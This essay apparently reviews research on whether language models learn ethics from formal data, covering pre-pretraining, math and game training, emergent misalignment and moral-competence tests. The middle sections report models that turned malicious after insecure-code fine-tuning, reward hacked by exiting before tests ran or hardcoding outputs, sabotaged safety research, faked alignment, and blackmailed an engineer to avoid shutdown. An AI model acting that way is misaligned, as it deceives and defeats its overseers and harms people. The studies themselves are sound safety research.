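Other researchers have reported large savings from different kinds of formal data. In *Procedural Pretraining*, Jiang, Shinnick and colleagues (2026) first trained a network on a small amount of output from simple algorithms, such as sorting a list or removing duplicates. The network then needed only 55% as much web text to predict such text as well as a network trained without this step. In *Training Language Models via Neural Cellular Automata*, Lee, Han and colleagues (2026) used grids of coloured cells in which a hidden rule determines each cell's next colour from its neighbours. The network had to work out a new rule for every sequence. Training on these grids improved text prediction by up to 6%, a larger gain than training on ten times as much extra English produced. Lee and colleagues suggest that text is good training material because of its structure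 rather than its meaning, but expect models to acquire meaning from human language afterwards.

The gain from the grids depended on an unrelated setting. Stern, Rocktäschel and colleagues repeated one of these experiments in *Rethinking Pre-pretraining* (2026) and found that grid training improved the network by 5.4%. They then changed the size of the token codes' random starting values. This change alone improved the network without grid training by 9.0%, and grid training no longer gave an advantage.

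Stern and colleagues also compared the methods using the same amount of computation for each. Training on formal data never improved text prediction more than training on ordinary text did, even when the ordinary text was the same 100 million tokens repeated. When formal training was added to the full text training, it helped networks trained on 50 or 100 million tokens of text, but not those trained on a billion. The networks also lost their skill at the formal task soon after they started training on text.

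Chance also affects whether such training helps. In *Instability of LLM Pre-Pretraining*, Riazhskykh, Luu and Bojar (2026) trained networks on brackets and then on one of six European languages, running each experiment with three random seeds. With the smallest networks, performance on English improved on all three seeds in seven of eight set-ups, but performance on Albanian did so in only one.

The best evidence for a lasting benefit comes from larger models. Yamaguchi, Inaba and colleagues (2026), in *Synthetic Pre-pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior*, trained models with up to 7 billion parameters. At 3 billion parameters, bracket training still raised the average score on ten language tests by more than a point after 100 billion tokens of text. This doesn't directly contradict Stern and colleagues, who mainly measured text prediction. But the study did not vary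 the models' starting weights, so the gain might also shrink with better ones.

One proposed explanation is that the models keep an ability to find a particular earlier symbol, which both matching a bracket and repeating a list require. Models became more reliable at repeating a list of nouns from earlier in a passage, while scores on a grammar test went up in some models and down in others. An exercise that only required the model to notice whether a symbol had already appeared lowered the average language score by 7.2 points.

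Finding earlier details also matters in moral stories. If Ann lends Ben money on the first page and he buys a boat on the tenth, a reader who has forgotten the loan will miss why Ann is angry. Bracket training could help a model learn what "owed" means from fewer stories, but the stories would still have to show that borrowers should repay. When Yamaguchi and colleagues replaced the usual data mixture with only code and mathematics, the benefit of bracket training fell from 1.9 points to 0.2. Bracket training therefore seems to have helped the models learn from human prose.

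### Mathematics after text

Models are usually trained on human text before they are trained with verifiable rewards. In *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, Huan, Li and colleagues (2025) took Qwen3-14B-Base, already pretrained on text, and trained it further on mathematics problems alone. They trained one version by rewarding correct final answers. They trained two others to imitate a larger model's written solutions, one with the larger model's long reasoning included and one without it. The table shows average accuracy on four mathematics tests and four tests they call "non-reasoning".

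| Training | Mathematics | Non-reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| None | 27.7% | 45.7% |
| Reward for correct answers | 53.8% | 53.2% |
| Imitating solutions with long reasoning | 49.8% | 21.1% |
| Imitating solutions without it | 32.3% | 29.0% |

The training method therefore mattered a great deal. Imitation trains a model to reproduce somebody else's sentences, whereas reinforcement makes some of the model's own answers more likely. Huan and colleagues found that reinforcement changed the model's choice of words much less than imitation did, which may be why the model forgot less.

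Most of the rise in the last column came from a single test, in which the model answers questions about a passage in conversation. Its score on that test rose from 10.0% to 28.2%, while its score for following instructions hardly changed, from 69.2% to 70.0%. Researchers can mark the answers on all four tests as right or wrong, so the results concern transfer to other subjects, which is easier to show than transfer to work with no correct answer.

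### Separating the questions from the reward

Mathematics training usually differs from chat training in both the questions and how the answers are scored. Yin, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Where and What to Reward?*, varied these separately. Each time, they trained Qwen3-4B-Base on 5,000 prompts with the same algorithm. The prompts were competition mathematics, questions from many school and university subjects, or ordinary chat requests. The reward came either from a verifier, which checks the final answer against a known one, or from a reward model, a network trained on human preferences to score a whole response. Chat requests have no known answers, so only the reward model could score them.

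The table shows accuracy on MATH500, a set of mathematics problems, and win rates on two tests of open-ended conversation, in which an AI judge compares the model's reply with another model's. A win rate of 50% would mean that the judge chose each model's replies equally often.

| Prompts | Reward | MATH500 | AlpacaEval | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No further training | – | 71.6 | 4.3 | 26.5 |
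| Mathematics | Verifier | 79.8 | 29.9 | 64.2 |
| Mathematics | Reward model | 78.8 | 34.3 | 65.8 |
| Many subjects | Verifier | 77.6 | 35.1 | 65.9 |
| Many subjects | Reward model | 78.6 | 47.8 | 73.7 |
| Chat | Reward model | 79.2 | 61.2 | 79.4 |

Training on checkable mathematics greatly improved work with no checkable answer. But chat training improved that work about twice as much on AlpacaEval. It also raised the mathematics score by almost the same amount as the mathematics training did, although the model never saw a correct answer to any of the chat prompts. Yin and colleagues found a similar pattern in a model with 8 billion parameters.

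Suppose a pupil asks for the area of a triangle, and the model writes two replies, one clear and correct, the other muddled but correct by luck. The verifier gives both the same score. A reward model can score them differently, but only if the prompts allow replies to differ. Requests for advice allow more variation than competition problems, which would explain why the reward model made the most difference with chat prompts. Yin and colleagues suggest that the reward model may also have learned something about what correct reasoning looks like.

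Training on mathematics probably helped conversation because the base model had learned to continue text, not to answer people. To earn a reward from the verifier, it had to address the question, work towards an answer and finish, and these habits are useful in almost any conversation. General-Reasoner-4B trained on 46 times as many checkable prompts but scored only 30.3 on AlpacaEval, which suggests that mathematics did not teach the model what makes a conversation good. If it had, more mathematics should have helped more. The comparison is not decisive, because General-Reasoner-4B's training differed in other ways too. With chat prompts, by contrast, the score rose from 34.8 after 1,000 prompts to 61.2 after 5,000, though the larger set also meant more training steps.

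The size of the gap depends on the judge. Yin and colleagues used the language model Qwen2-72B-Instruct as the judge for the scores in the table. When Gemini 3.8 Flash judged the same models, the AlpacaEval score fell from 29.9 to 8.9 for the model trained on mathematics and from 61.2 to 21.9 for the one trained on chat. The order stayed the same, and on Arena-Hard the chat model also kept its lead after an adjustment for length and formatting. But AI judges and reward models may share biases, such as favoring confident or flattering replies, so a model trained to score well with one could score well with the others without giving better advice.

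None of the study's nine benchmarks concerns ethics, and it is hard to predict from them how training would affect answers to moral questions. If moral questions are like mathematics problems, which a text-pretrained model can often but not reliably answer well, either a verifier or a reward model might help. If they are more like requests for advice, a verifier would bring an early improvement and then little more. The reward model would share a weakness with other training on human feedback, which can favour answers that recommend a harmful diet if the judges like them.

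### Training on games

Games might prepare a model for social life better than equations do, because other players have aims of their own. In *GIFT*, Lyu, Xu and colleagues (2026) took models pretrained on text and trained them on mathematics and three games. In the first game, the model chose a move from a payoff table, as in the Prisoner's Dilemma. The second was tic-tac-toe, and the third was Who's the Spy, in which players describe a secret word and then vote on which of them was given a different one. The researchers rewarded the models for playing the games well but, unlike Tennant and colleagues, gave no bonus for moral conduct.

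The table shows Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's scores on four general tests. SocialIQA has multiple-choice questions about people's motives and reactions. In CommonGen, the model must write a sensible sentence that uses given words. MMLU and MMLU-Pro test knowledge and reasoning in many subjects.

| Training | SocialIQA | CommonGen | MMLU | MMLU-Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No further training | 75.4 | 26.4 | 71.4 | 40.2 |
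| Mathematics | 75.9 | 35.2 | 66.5 | 32.5 |
| Payoff tables | 76.2 | 26.1 | 73.2 | 44.5 |
| Tic-tac-toe | 76.4 | 28.9 | 73.4 | 46.4 |
| Who's the Spy | 74.9 | 28.4 | 71.3 | 41.2 |
| Mathematics and all three games | 75.6 | 37.2 | 72.7 | 44.1 |

The social scores barely changed, and all six lie within 1.5 points of one another, too small a difference to support a claim about social understanding. The highest came from tic-tac-toe, which has no social content beyond an opponent, and the lowest from the one game that involves talking and suspicion. The combined training did help with writing sentences and with MMLU-Pro, but the paper's headline figure exaggerates the advantage. The paper reports that games raised the average on these four tests from 42.00, with mathematics alone, to 57.39. The four scores for mathematics alone average 52.51, so the gain is about 5 points rather than 15.

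Mathematics training alone raised the SocialIQA score of a smaller model, with 1.5 billion parameters, from 27.6 to 65.9. Each question has three possible answers, so random guessing would score about 33. A model that scores below that is probably failing to give its answer in the required form, at least some of the time. Equations contain nothing about why a guest might feel embarrassed, so the mathematics can hardly have taught the model that. More likely, the model had already learned a good deal about embarrassment from text, and the training made it better at answering questions.

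### What the base model already knew

The same difficulty affects every result from a text-pretrained model. *Thinking Sparks!* (2025), a study of how training on checkable tasks changes a model's attention heads, cites evidence from Morris and colleagues that verifiable rewards may mostly activate abilities a model already has, not add new knowledge. Chat training also improves performance in mathematics, which fits this explanation because chat prompts contain little instruction in algebra.

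Some evidence suggests that training does more than bring out a model's usual best answer. Yin and colleagues gave their models up to 32 attempts at each problem from a mathematics competition. The trained models solved more problems than the base model at every number of attempts, so the base model was not simply picking the wrong one of its first few answers, though it might have caught up with many more attempts. The improvement was also in mathematics, which the models could practise during training, and mathematics problems give no practice at judging cruelty.

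A limited search found no study that measured moral reasoning before and after training on mathematics or code alone, though training on flawed code can change a model's ethical conduct. The closest result is in *Consistency Is Not Validity* (2026), which describes a small language model that was rewarded for the quality of its arguments about moral dilemmas from literature. Its verdicts became more decisive and changed less when the material was reordered. But it became worse at interpreting fables and more willing to accept a user's framing of a situation. The training improved consistency, which is one of the few features of moral judgement that a program can check, without improving the judgement itself.

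To find out whether mathematics adds anything ethical, researchers would have to control what the model reads first. They could pretrain two models that differ only in whether their text contains moral language, and then train a copy of each with rewards for correct mathematics and another copy with random rewards. This gives four models:

| | Text with moral language | Text without it |
|---|---|---|
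| **Rewards for correct mathematics** | A | B |
| **Random rewards** | C | D |

All four models would then get the same small set of acts labelled "cruel" or "not cruel" and classify new ones. If A beats C but B does no better than D, mathematics only helps a model use the ethics it has read. If B beats D, mathematics has contributed something that the text did not.

Even then, mathematics might only have made the model better at learning any category from examples, much as bracket training makes it better at finding earlier details. To test this, the researchers would need to teach all four models an equally hard category unrelated to morality, such as which objects count as furniture. B's advantage over D would suggest that mathematics had brought it closer to an ethical concept in particular only if that advantage were larger for cruelty than for furniture.

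The reward training would take relatively little computing. Each of Yin and colleagues' runs with the smaller model took about three hours on one machine with eight graphics processors. Pretraining a capable model twice would take far more, and removing moral language from its training text would be harder still. Deleting words like "cruel" and "wrong" would leave the moral content of apologies, thank-you notes, court reports and most novels, and even a mathematics problem may involve dividing a cake fairly. Training a model on rules alone would avoid the filtering, but that model would not learn the language it needs to read the test.

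## Why training on code can change a model's ethical conduct

Training a model on code can change its ethical conduct even when nobody intends it to. In the best-known case, models trained to write code that hackers could exploit became malicious on subjects unrelated to programming. Jan Betley and colleagues reported this in *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), a version of which later appeared in *Nature*. Code is formal, so the result might seem to show that models can learn ethics, or at least unethical conduct, from formal rules.

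### Insecure code without a warning

Betley and colleagues took models that already behaved well and fine-tuned them, or trained them further on a small set of examples. In each of the 6,000 examples, a user asks for code, such as a function that copies a file, and the assistant supplies code with a security hole without mentioning the flaw. According to Quanta Magazine's *The AI Was Fed Sloppy Code. It Turned Into Something Evil* (2025), when the researchers typed "I've had enough of my husband" and asked a fine-tuned model what to do, it suggested baking him muffins laced with antifreeze.

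After the fine-tuning, GPT-4o gave malicious answers 20% of the time on eight selected questions and 5.9% of the time on a larger set. The lower figure is the better guide to how often it gives such answers, because the researchers picked the eight questions for their interesting answers. Before the fine-tuning, GPT-4o almost never gave malicious answers. The smaller GPT-3.5 Turbo gave them less often than the fine-tuned GPT-4o, and GPT-4o mini gave them only when the question asked for an answer in code.

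Two controls help to identify the cause. The Decoder's *Training AI on bad code makes it admire Hitler* reports that a model fine-tuned on secure code showed no such change. In the more important control, users asked for insecure code for educational purposes, and the assistant gave the same replies as in the original training data. That model did not turn malicious either, so the flawed code can't be the whole cause. Giving such code to a student of computer security is helpful, but giving it without a warning to someone who will run it is a kind of betrayal, and only the model trained to do the latter turned malicious.

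The effect is far from universal. Schreiber and Goldstein (2026) reproduced it in GPT-4o in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, with the largest change on a test of deception. They then fine-tuned one version of each of 12 open models on secure code and another on insecure code, and had another model score both versions' completions of neutral sentences from 0 (worst) to 10 (best). The table shows how many points lower the insecure-code version scored in each of two runs.

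| Model | Parameters | First run | Second run |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 671 billion | 3.06 | 4.42 |
| Qwen3-235B | 235 billion | 1.02 | 1.21 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 70 billion | 0.99 (not significant) | 2.06 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1-Base | 671 billion | 1.34 (not significant) | 2.29 |
| Qwen3-30B-Base | 30 billion | 0.34 (not significant) | 1.00 |
| Seven others | 4 to 120 billion | No consistent effect | No consistent effect |

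DeepSeek-V3.1 completed the sentence "If someone betrayed me after I trusted them, I would" with "end the friendship" after training on secure code, and with a threat at gunpoint after training on insecure code. But in both of its runs, the model had learned at least 93% of the coding task by the eighth of about 40 training steps, before its other answers got worse. So a model can evidently learn to write insecure code without becoming malicious.

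### Cheating, and permission to cheat

Betley and colleagues trained their models to imitate bad code. In November 2025, Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic reported a similar effect from reinforcement learning, in which the models learned by trial and error that cheating was rewarded. The tasks were programming problems with tests that a program could pass without solving the problem. According to the summary in *Shallow Beliefs* (Jose and Stastny, 2026), models that learned to cheat also sabotaged safety research, cooperated with malicious actors and faked agreement with their training. When the instructions during training described cheating as acceptable, the models still cheated but showed little of the other misconduct.

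Jose and Stastny repeated the experiment with Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct. They took 103 programming problems and made the tests wrong, so that an honest solution would fail. The model could pass by ending the program before any test ran, or by returning the expected outputs without computing them. In some runs, the instructions included the sentence "Reward hacking is considered aligned behavior in this case" (reward hacking is the usual name for such cheating). Models trained without that sentence became more willing to blackmail people or frame a colleague for misconduct, while models trained with it scored about the same as models that had never learned to cheat. Another replication, by Golechha and colleagues, found no measurable benefit from such instructions.

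The scoring program gave the same reward with or without the added sentence. Its rules count a program that quits before the tests as a pass and don't mark this as cheating. The model must have learned from something other than the scoring program that this is cheating, and that cheats do other bad things as well.

Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) suggest a more modest explanation of why permission helps. An instruction to show a trait makes that trait less surprising, so training doesn't have to change the model as much overall. They fine-tuned a model on replies that were all in Spanish and all in capitals. When they added the instruction "You always speak in Spanish" during training, the model learned to use capitals but still answered in English afterwards. This explanation would apply to any trait, ethical or not.

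Jose and Stastny also tried giving permission before the reinforcement learning, by training the model on about 56,000 invented documents that presented reward hacking as a useful way for developers to find holes in their tests. The model then spoke well of reward hacking, even when challenged. Yet once it had learned to cheat, it behaved worse than models that had never seen the documents, with runs scoring 0.37 to 0.55 on a combined measure of misconduct, against 0.25 to 0.36 for those models. Other documents linked reward hacking to particular ethical stances, and models trained on them adopted those stances after learning to cheat. So text can determine what a model learns from cheating, but it seems easier to add a new association than to remove the existing one between cheating and other misconduct.

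### Traits that pass through numbers

Betley and colleagues also fine-tuned a model on numbers such as 666 and 1488, a neo-Nazi code, and that model also gave malicious advice. Those numbers have sinister meanings that a model could have learned only from human text. In 2025, however, Alex Cloud and colleagues found that training on numbers with no such meanings can also pass on a trait, an effect they called subliminal learning.

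In one example, Cloud and colleagues told one model, the teacher, to love owls and then asked it to continue lists of numbers. They threw out any reply that wasn't a plain list and fine-tuned a second model, the student, on the rest. The student then became more likely to name the owl as its favourite animal. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) notes that Cloud and colleagues found the effect reliably in GPT-4o and the GPT-4.1 models, and also in a smaller Qwen model.

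Cloud and colleagues found no transfer between models that had started from different weights, which is evidence against the idea that the student picks up a hint in the numbers. *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (Hadley and Gultepe, 2026) gives the example of a cat-loving model that writes more nines because cats have nine lives. Any model that had learned the saying could pick up that hint, whatever weights it had started from. Cloud and colleagues also gave a mathematical reason why shared starting weights matter, which a simplified version can illustrate.

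Suppose the teacher and student start with the same parameters, and learning to love owls changes the teacher's by a small amount **d**. On any input, the teacher's outputs then differ from the student's by about J**d**, where the matrix J records how much each output responds to each parameter. If the student takes a small training step, of size η, to reduce the squared difference, its parameters change by ηJᵀJ**d**. To see whether this change points the same way as the teacher's, we multiply the two together:

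**d**ᵀ(ηJᵀJ**d**) = η‖J**d**‖² ≥ 0

The result is positive whenever the outputs differ, whatever the input is about. For example, a network might have two parameters, *a* and *b*. The numbers it generates depend on *a* + *b*, and its preference for owls depends on *a* alone. Training the teacher to prefer owls raises its *a* by 1, which also shifts its numbers by 1. Training a student to match those numbers raises its *a* and *b* by ½ each, so its preference for owls rises too. If the student had different starting parameters, the ones that control its numbers might not affect its preference for owls.

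Hadley and Gultepe tested this idea by adding random noise to a model's weights and using the same noisy copy as both teacher and student. The students' preferences shifted 1.9 times as much as they did without noise in one model, and 1.3 times as much in another. Noise should have weakened the signal if it depended on learned associations, such as the one between cats and nines.

A shared start is not strictly necessary. Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, compared many pairs of small models. When teacher and student were the same model, 97% of students preferred the animal more strongly than any control student did, and the median rise among them was 35.3 percentage points. When the starting weights and the order of the training data both differed, the figures were 19% and 0.8 points. In some of these models, the frequency of each number was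 enough to transmit much of the preference, even when the sequence was scrambled.

The transfer also depends partly on meaning. *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026) reports that traits related to the teacher's tend to pass to the student along with it, sometimes more strongly than the teacher's own trait. This is possibly because the student has already organised its concepts by meaning, so even a meaningless push towards one concept also moves the student towards related ones.

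Bad conduct can spread in this way too. In *Beyond Owls* (2026), a student learned from its teacher's number sequences to cheat in a chess game. There is nothing dishonest about a list of numbers, so the student can't have worked out from its training data that it should cheat. A change in a model's conduct after training on code therefore doesn't by itself show that the model found anything ethical in the code. *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026) also points out that the earlier experiments on preferences cannot distinguish a student that has come to love owls from one in which the concept of an owl is merely more active.

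### Advice that changed what a model did

Conduct can also improve in situations far from the training data. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) tested Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 in fictional dilemmas. In one, the model has access to a company's email, where it finds that an engineer is about to shut it down, along with evidence of his affair that it could use to blackmail him. The others tempt it to sabotage research or frame somebody for a crime. The table shows how often, on average, the model did these things after different kinds of further training.

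| Further training | Amount of text (tokens) | Harmful choices |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 22% |
| Examples of resisting similar temptations | 30 million | 15% |
| The same, with better ethical reasoning | about 30 million | about 3% |
| More examples with that reasoning | about 85 million | about 1% |
| Advice to users facing their own dilemmas | 3 million | about 1% |

The last row is striking because the model never practised resisting a temptation of its own. In that training, a user faces the dilemma and the assistant only gives advice. The quality of the advice mattered a great deal. Claude had rewritten each answer to fit Anthropic's constitution, a document on how its models should act and why, and without this step the rate was 19%. In other experiments, training on documents about the constitution and on stories about AIs that behave well cut blackmail from 65% to 19%, though the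 stories were not about blackmail.

The evidence only partly supports the idea that the model learned why blackmail is wrong and applied the reason to a new case. Examples with good explanations did work much better than examples of the right choice alone. But the model behaved worse when the story gave the AI a name other than Claude, and a reason not to blackmail an engineer doesn't depend on the AI's name. Kutasov and colleagues think that the model sometimes slips out of the character its safety training gave it and acts as it expects an AI in a story to act. Training on good advice may therefore have strengthened the character from safety training as much as it taught a principle. The researchers say they don't fully understand why their methods work.

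### Ethical concepts or a general trait?

These changes have two main explanations. The model may relate the code to ethical concepts it learned from text, recognising a concealed flaw as a betrayal and becoming more like an author who would betray someone. Or training may shift some general trait that affects many answers at once, without any grasp of ethics. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (Nadaf, 2026) describes a similar choice between "inference" about the author and "accumulation" of side effects.

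Studies of the models' internal activity offer some support for the first explanation. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) used a tool that separates a network's activity into many simpler features, and compared models before and after fine-tuning. Some features that grew stronger belonged to what they call a misaligned persona. In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) searched a million web documents for the origin of such features and kept finding stories about villains and domination. Turning up a single feature made well-behaved models give harmful answers up to 62% of the time. The models seem to have learned what a villain is like from human writing, before anyone trained them on bad code.

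Nadaf tested whether such a persona existed before fine-tuning. He gave a 14-billion-parameter model the same text twice, once with instructions describing the speaker as reckless and once as careful, and recorded how its internal activity differed. The difference was similar in four unrelated subjects, including code. Removing the component of its activity that matched this difference throughout fine-tuning on bad advice cut harmful answers from 27.7% to zero, while removing a random component of the same size had no effect. Adding the matching component to the original model, without fine-tuning, produced harmful answers up to 45.4% of the time.

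This is strong evidence that the component matters, but weaker evidence about what it is. Removing it also stopped the model from learning the bad advice, so the model may have stayed harmless because it learned very little. The educational control also failed in Nadaf's model. Versions trained on insecure code gave harmful answers 1.8% to 5.2% of the time, compared with 4.5% to 8.0% for versions trained on the same code with an educational purpose. A small difference in the expected direction appeared only in the first training step. If a smaller model doesn't distinguish insecure code presented as a betrayal from the same code presented as a lesson, its change of conduct can hardly depend on recognising the betrayal.

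In *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) argue that an evil persona does not explain emergent misalignment. They used the original model's internal activity to measure how close each test question was to the fine-tuning data. Closer questions drew more harmful answers, with an average correlation of −0.73 between distance and harm. Models that were only instructed to be evil showed no consistent relationship between the two. Putting the same training content in a different format, such as turning medical advice into code, cut the effect by about half on average. Removing an internal direction associated with harm in one fine-tuned model did not always reduce harm in another. When they took the direction from an insecure-code model and removed it from a model trained on bad medical advice, harmful answers rose from 4.5% to 15.3%.

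These results are evidence against a single switch from good to evil. They are weaker evidence against concepts learned from text, because the original model also learned from text which questions are similar. A greater problem for the ethical reading is that training on harmless bad taste can have the same effect. Li, Dai and colleagues cite work in which a model trained to express unpopular preferences, such as a fondness for out-of-tune recorder solos, also became misaligned. That model may have generalized a tendency to say things people dislike, which overlaps with wrongdoing but isn't the same.

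*Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) proposes instead that narrow fine-tuning erodes a model's earlier safety training. This may partly explain the effect, and Schreiber and Goldstein did find that conduct worsened more in models that had behaved better beforehand. But Wang and colleagues also found the effect in models that had never had safety training.

Both explanations are probably partly right. In GPT-4o, the educational control is hard to explain unless the model was sensitive to the purpose of the code, and it could have learned to recognise such purposes only from text. But this sensitivity might be only an association between concealed flaws and villains. A model could have that association without understanding what is wrong with betraying someone, just as a child can know that the man in the black hat is the villain before understanding the plot. The malicious answers don't show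 whether the model understands this, since people who understand cruelty can become cruel.

### A matching test without human text

These experiments don't show that ethical meaning can arise from rules alone, because all the language models in them had first learned from human text. Even the models without safety training had learned from stories about villains. The nearest thing to an exception is an experiment in which Cloud and colleagues used a small network for handwritten digits to show that subliminal learning needs no language. But the student network in that experiment learned to recognize digits, which involves no ethical meaning.

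To find out whether the text was essential, researchers could try a similar experiment on a rule-only model. They could train a network from random weights in a grid world where several robots gather food, send each other signals and write short programs for one another. They would then fine-tune copies of it on one narrow habit:

| Copy | What it learns to do when another robot asks for a program |
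|---|---|
| Harm | Supply one that works but leaves the other robot's food open to loss |
| Practice | Supply the same program, but only after a signal that starts a practice round, where losses don't count |
| Quirk | Supply one that works but makes pointless extra turns |

The habit should not raise the network's own score, because otherwise the network might just be learning to pursue that score. The practice copy serves the same purpose as the security class, and the quirk copy shows how much any odd training disrupts behaviour. After fine-tuning, researchers would look for harmful behaviour that the training never included, such as sending false signals about food or blocking another robot's path. If this appeared in the first copy but not in the practice or quirk copies, the network must have connected different ways of making others worse off. Researchers could then look for a shared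 component in the original network, as Nadaf did, and test whether removing it prevents the spread.

A negative result would be hard to interpret, because the network might be too small to show the effect. Among the open models that Schreiber and Goldstein tested, only those with more than 200 billion parameters showed it in both runs, and a network trained on a grid world would be far smaller. A positive result would be a discovery, since it would show that training on rules can produce a general representation of harm to others, where harm means lowering their scores. It would not show that the network regarded such harm as wrong, because the same scores could represent points in a game or people's lives.

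We would learn much less if the robots passed the habit on through unrelated moves. The formula for subliminal learning applies to any network, so a harmful teacher could influence a student with the same starting weights even if neither represented harm. The experiment by Kutasov and colleagues would be the hardest to reproduce with the robots, because their signals would need to be able to express a reason.

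## How to test whether a model grasps ethical meaning

Suppose a landlord keeps a tenant's deposit by inventing damage to the carpet. A language model might predict that most people would call this wrong. It might explain that the landlord lied and that the money belongs to the tenant. It might refuse if the landlord asks it to write a letter claiming the carpet was damaged. A model can do any of these without the others, so we can infer little about the rest from a test of one.

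*Would ChatGPT Let Me Eat My Dead Dog?* reports that GPT-5 consistently condemned a set of morally questionable acts but often helped users who asked for assistance with them. It always refused in a comparison case where the user stated a malicious purpose. The mismatch was clearest for acts that offend people without harming anyone. This makes it harder to interpret, because someone who thinks it is wrong to eat a dead pet might still believe that other adults may decide for themselves.

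### Understanding as an ability

In 2009, the philosopher Alison Hills gave an account of moral understanding that suggests what to test. In her example, Eleanor enjoys eating meat but has begun to wonder about it. A friend she has good reason to trust tells her it is wrong, and Eleanor believes her. If the friend is right, Eleanor may know that eating meat is wrong, but she doesn't understand why. She couldn't explain the reason to anyone else, or work out whether it also applies to leather shoes.

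On Hills's account, someone who understands why an act is wrong can, in normal circumstances:

1. follow another person's explanation of why it is wrong
2. explain it in their own words
3. conclude from the reason that the act is wrong
4. draw the right conclusion in a similar case, where the reason is slightly different
5. find the reason, when told that the act is wrong
6. find the reason in a similar case

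A text-pretrained model is like Eleanor with millions of friends who have also told it their reasons, so it could show much of what this list requires by repeating explanations it has read. Abilities 4 and 6 are harder to imitate if the cases are really new. The list doesn't include feelings or consciousness, so one can apply it to a machine without first settling whether the machine has any. It also leaves out conduct, although Hills valued understanding partly because people need it to do the right thing for the right reasons.

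In a 2026 *Nature* paper, Haas, Bridgers, Manzini and others make a similar distinction between moral performance and moral competence. According to UAB Reporter (2026), performance means producing morally appropriate answers, and competence means producing them because of the considerations that make them appropriate. Competence therefore also depends on what caused the answer, so a model that gives the right verdict and then a good reason lacks competence if the reason played no part in producing the verdict.

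### Matching people's verdicts

Early tests checked only a model's verdicts. *Aligning AI With Shared Human Values* (2020) introduced ETHICS, a benchmark in which models classify short scenarios, for example as morally acceptable or wrong. Delphi (2021) was a model trained specifically on moral judgements crowdsourced from ordinary people. Schröder, Morgenroth and colleagues note in *Large Language Models Do Not Simulate Human Psychology* (2025) that Delphi predicted such judgements better than GPT-4 but also picked up biases from its training data.

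Models turned out not to need special training to match people's moral judgments. In 2023, Dillion and colleagues found that GPT-3.5's moral ratings of 464 scenarios had a correlation of 0.95 with people's. ETHICS and Delphi are now mainly of historical interest. In *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?*, Zhu and Lazar (2026) think that pretraining on text, followed by training on instructions and human feedback, was enough to solve at least a basic kind of moral reasoning. Still, when Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar surveyed 69 papers from 2020 to 2025 on evaluating models' morals in *Beyond Verdicts*, they found too much emphasis on verdicts and too little on reasoning.

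A high average also hides where a model goes wrong. *The Pluralistic Moral Gap* (2025) compares models' judgements with people's on detailed real-life dilemmas. The two matched well when people agreed with one another, but much less well when people were divided. We would expect this pattern from a system that had learned what most people say, whether or not it had learned why they say it.

### Changing a word

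Schröder and colleagues suspected that models match people's verdicts partly because the test scenarios resemble text they have read. They took 30 of Dillion's scenarios and changed only a few letters or words in each to alter its meaning. They asked 374 people in the United States to rate either the original or the reworded versions from −4 (extremely unethical) to +4 (extremely ethical), and gave the same task to four models. The table shows average ratings before and after the change for people and for one of the models, GPT-4o-mini.

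| Original scenario | Change | People | GPT-4o-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Campaigning to release wrongfully convicted prisoners | "rightfully" | 2.60 → −1.35 | 3.86 → 3.81 |
| Cutting off a local elder's beard to shame him | "to shave him" | −2.94 → 0.48 | −3.90 → −3.82 |
| Finding an expensive briefcase and trying to locate its owner | "its key" | 3.36 → −0.47 | 3.64 → 3.74 |
| Setting traps to kill stray cats | "rats" | −2.78 → 1.24 | −3.96 → −1.59 |
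| Closing the lift door before an elderly neighbour can get in | "mosquito" | −2.36 → 1.22 | −3.47 → −3.28 |

The models' ratings correlated with people's at 0.97 to 0.99 for the original scenarios, but at 0.46 to 0.64 for the reworded ones. Rewording changed people's ratings by 2.20 points on average and GPT-4o-mini's by 0.42. One of the four models, CENTAUR, is a version of Llama 3.1 fine-tuned on about 10 million human responses from psychology experiments, and it did no better than Llama itself.

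These results are strong evidence that matching human ratings on familiar scenarios does not show understanding, since a model that understood why the campaign was admirable would have taken into account who it was for. They are weak evidence about the best current models, because the four models tested were not the strongest available even in 2025. Some of the new scenarios are also so odd that people disagreed about them, and the right rating for one of them, shutting out a mosquito, is unclear.

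Other changes to a question should not affect a model's answer, but do. *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements* (Oh and Demberg, 2025) found that models' moral choices could depend on whether the options were labelled "Case 1" and "Case 2" or "(A)" and "(B)". This casts doubt on earlier conclusions about which moral principles models favour, since the models may sometimes have been favouring a label or a position in the list. The models that Tennant and colleagues trained on the Prisoner's Dilemma had the same weakness.

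Haas and colleagues propose tests that make both kinds of change systematically. They begin with the facsimile problem, their term for the possibility that a model has read the standard dilemmas and the experts' commentary on them. Researchers should therefore write cases that no model has seen, including some designed to mislead it. One example involves the complicated family relationships that artificial insemination can create. A model that relied on resemblance might call such an arrangement incest, even if no relatives had sex.

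Researchers would then vary each case. Lying to your wife is usually wrong, but not if you are hiding the plans for her surprise party, and it makes no difference whether you lie on a Monday or a Tuesday. A competent model's verdict should depend on the party but not on the day. Researchers would also repeat each question in several formats, because models have sometimes given opposite answers to the same question in short written replies and in multiple choice. Changing the details of a case also gives some evidence about what causes a verdict. If a model cites a promise as its reason, researchers can remove the promise from the story and see whether the verdict changes.

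Some of this testing can be automated. *A Scalable Approach to Evaluating Moral Sensitivity in LLMs* (2026) describes a test that generates many short stories and checks whether a model picks out the same moral features after irrelevant changes. This avoids using another language model to judge the answers, which would assume that the judge already has the competence being tested. But a model that listed "honesty" and "harm" for every story would pass this check, so the test also needs changes that should alter the answer.

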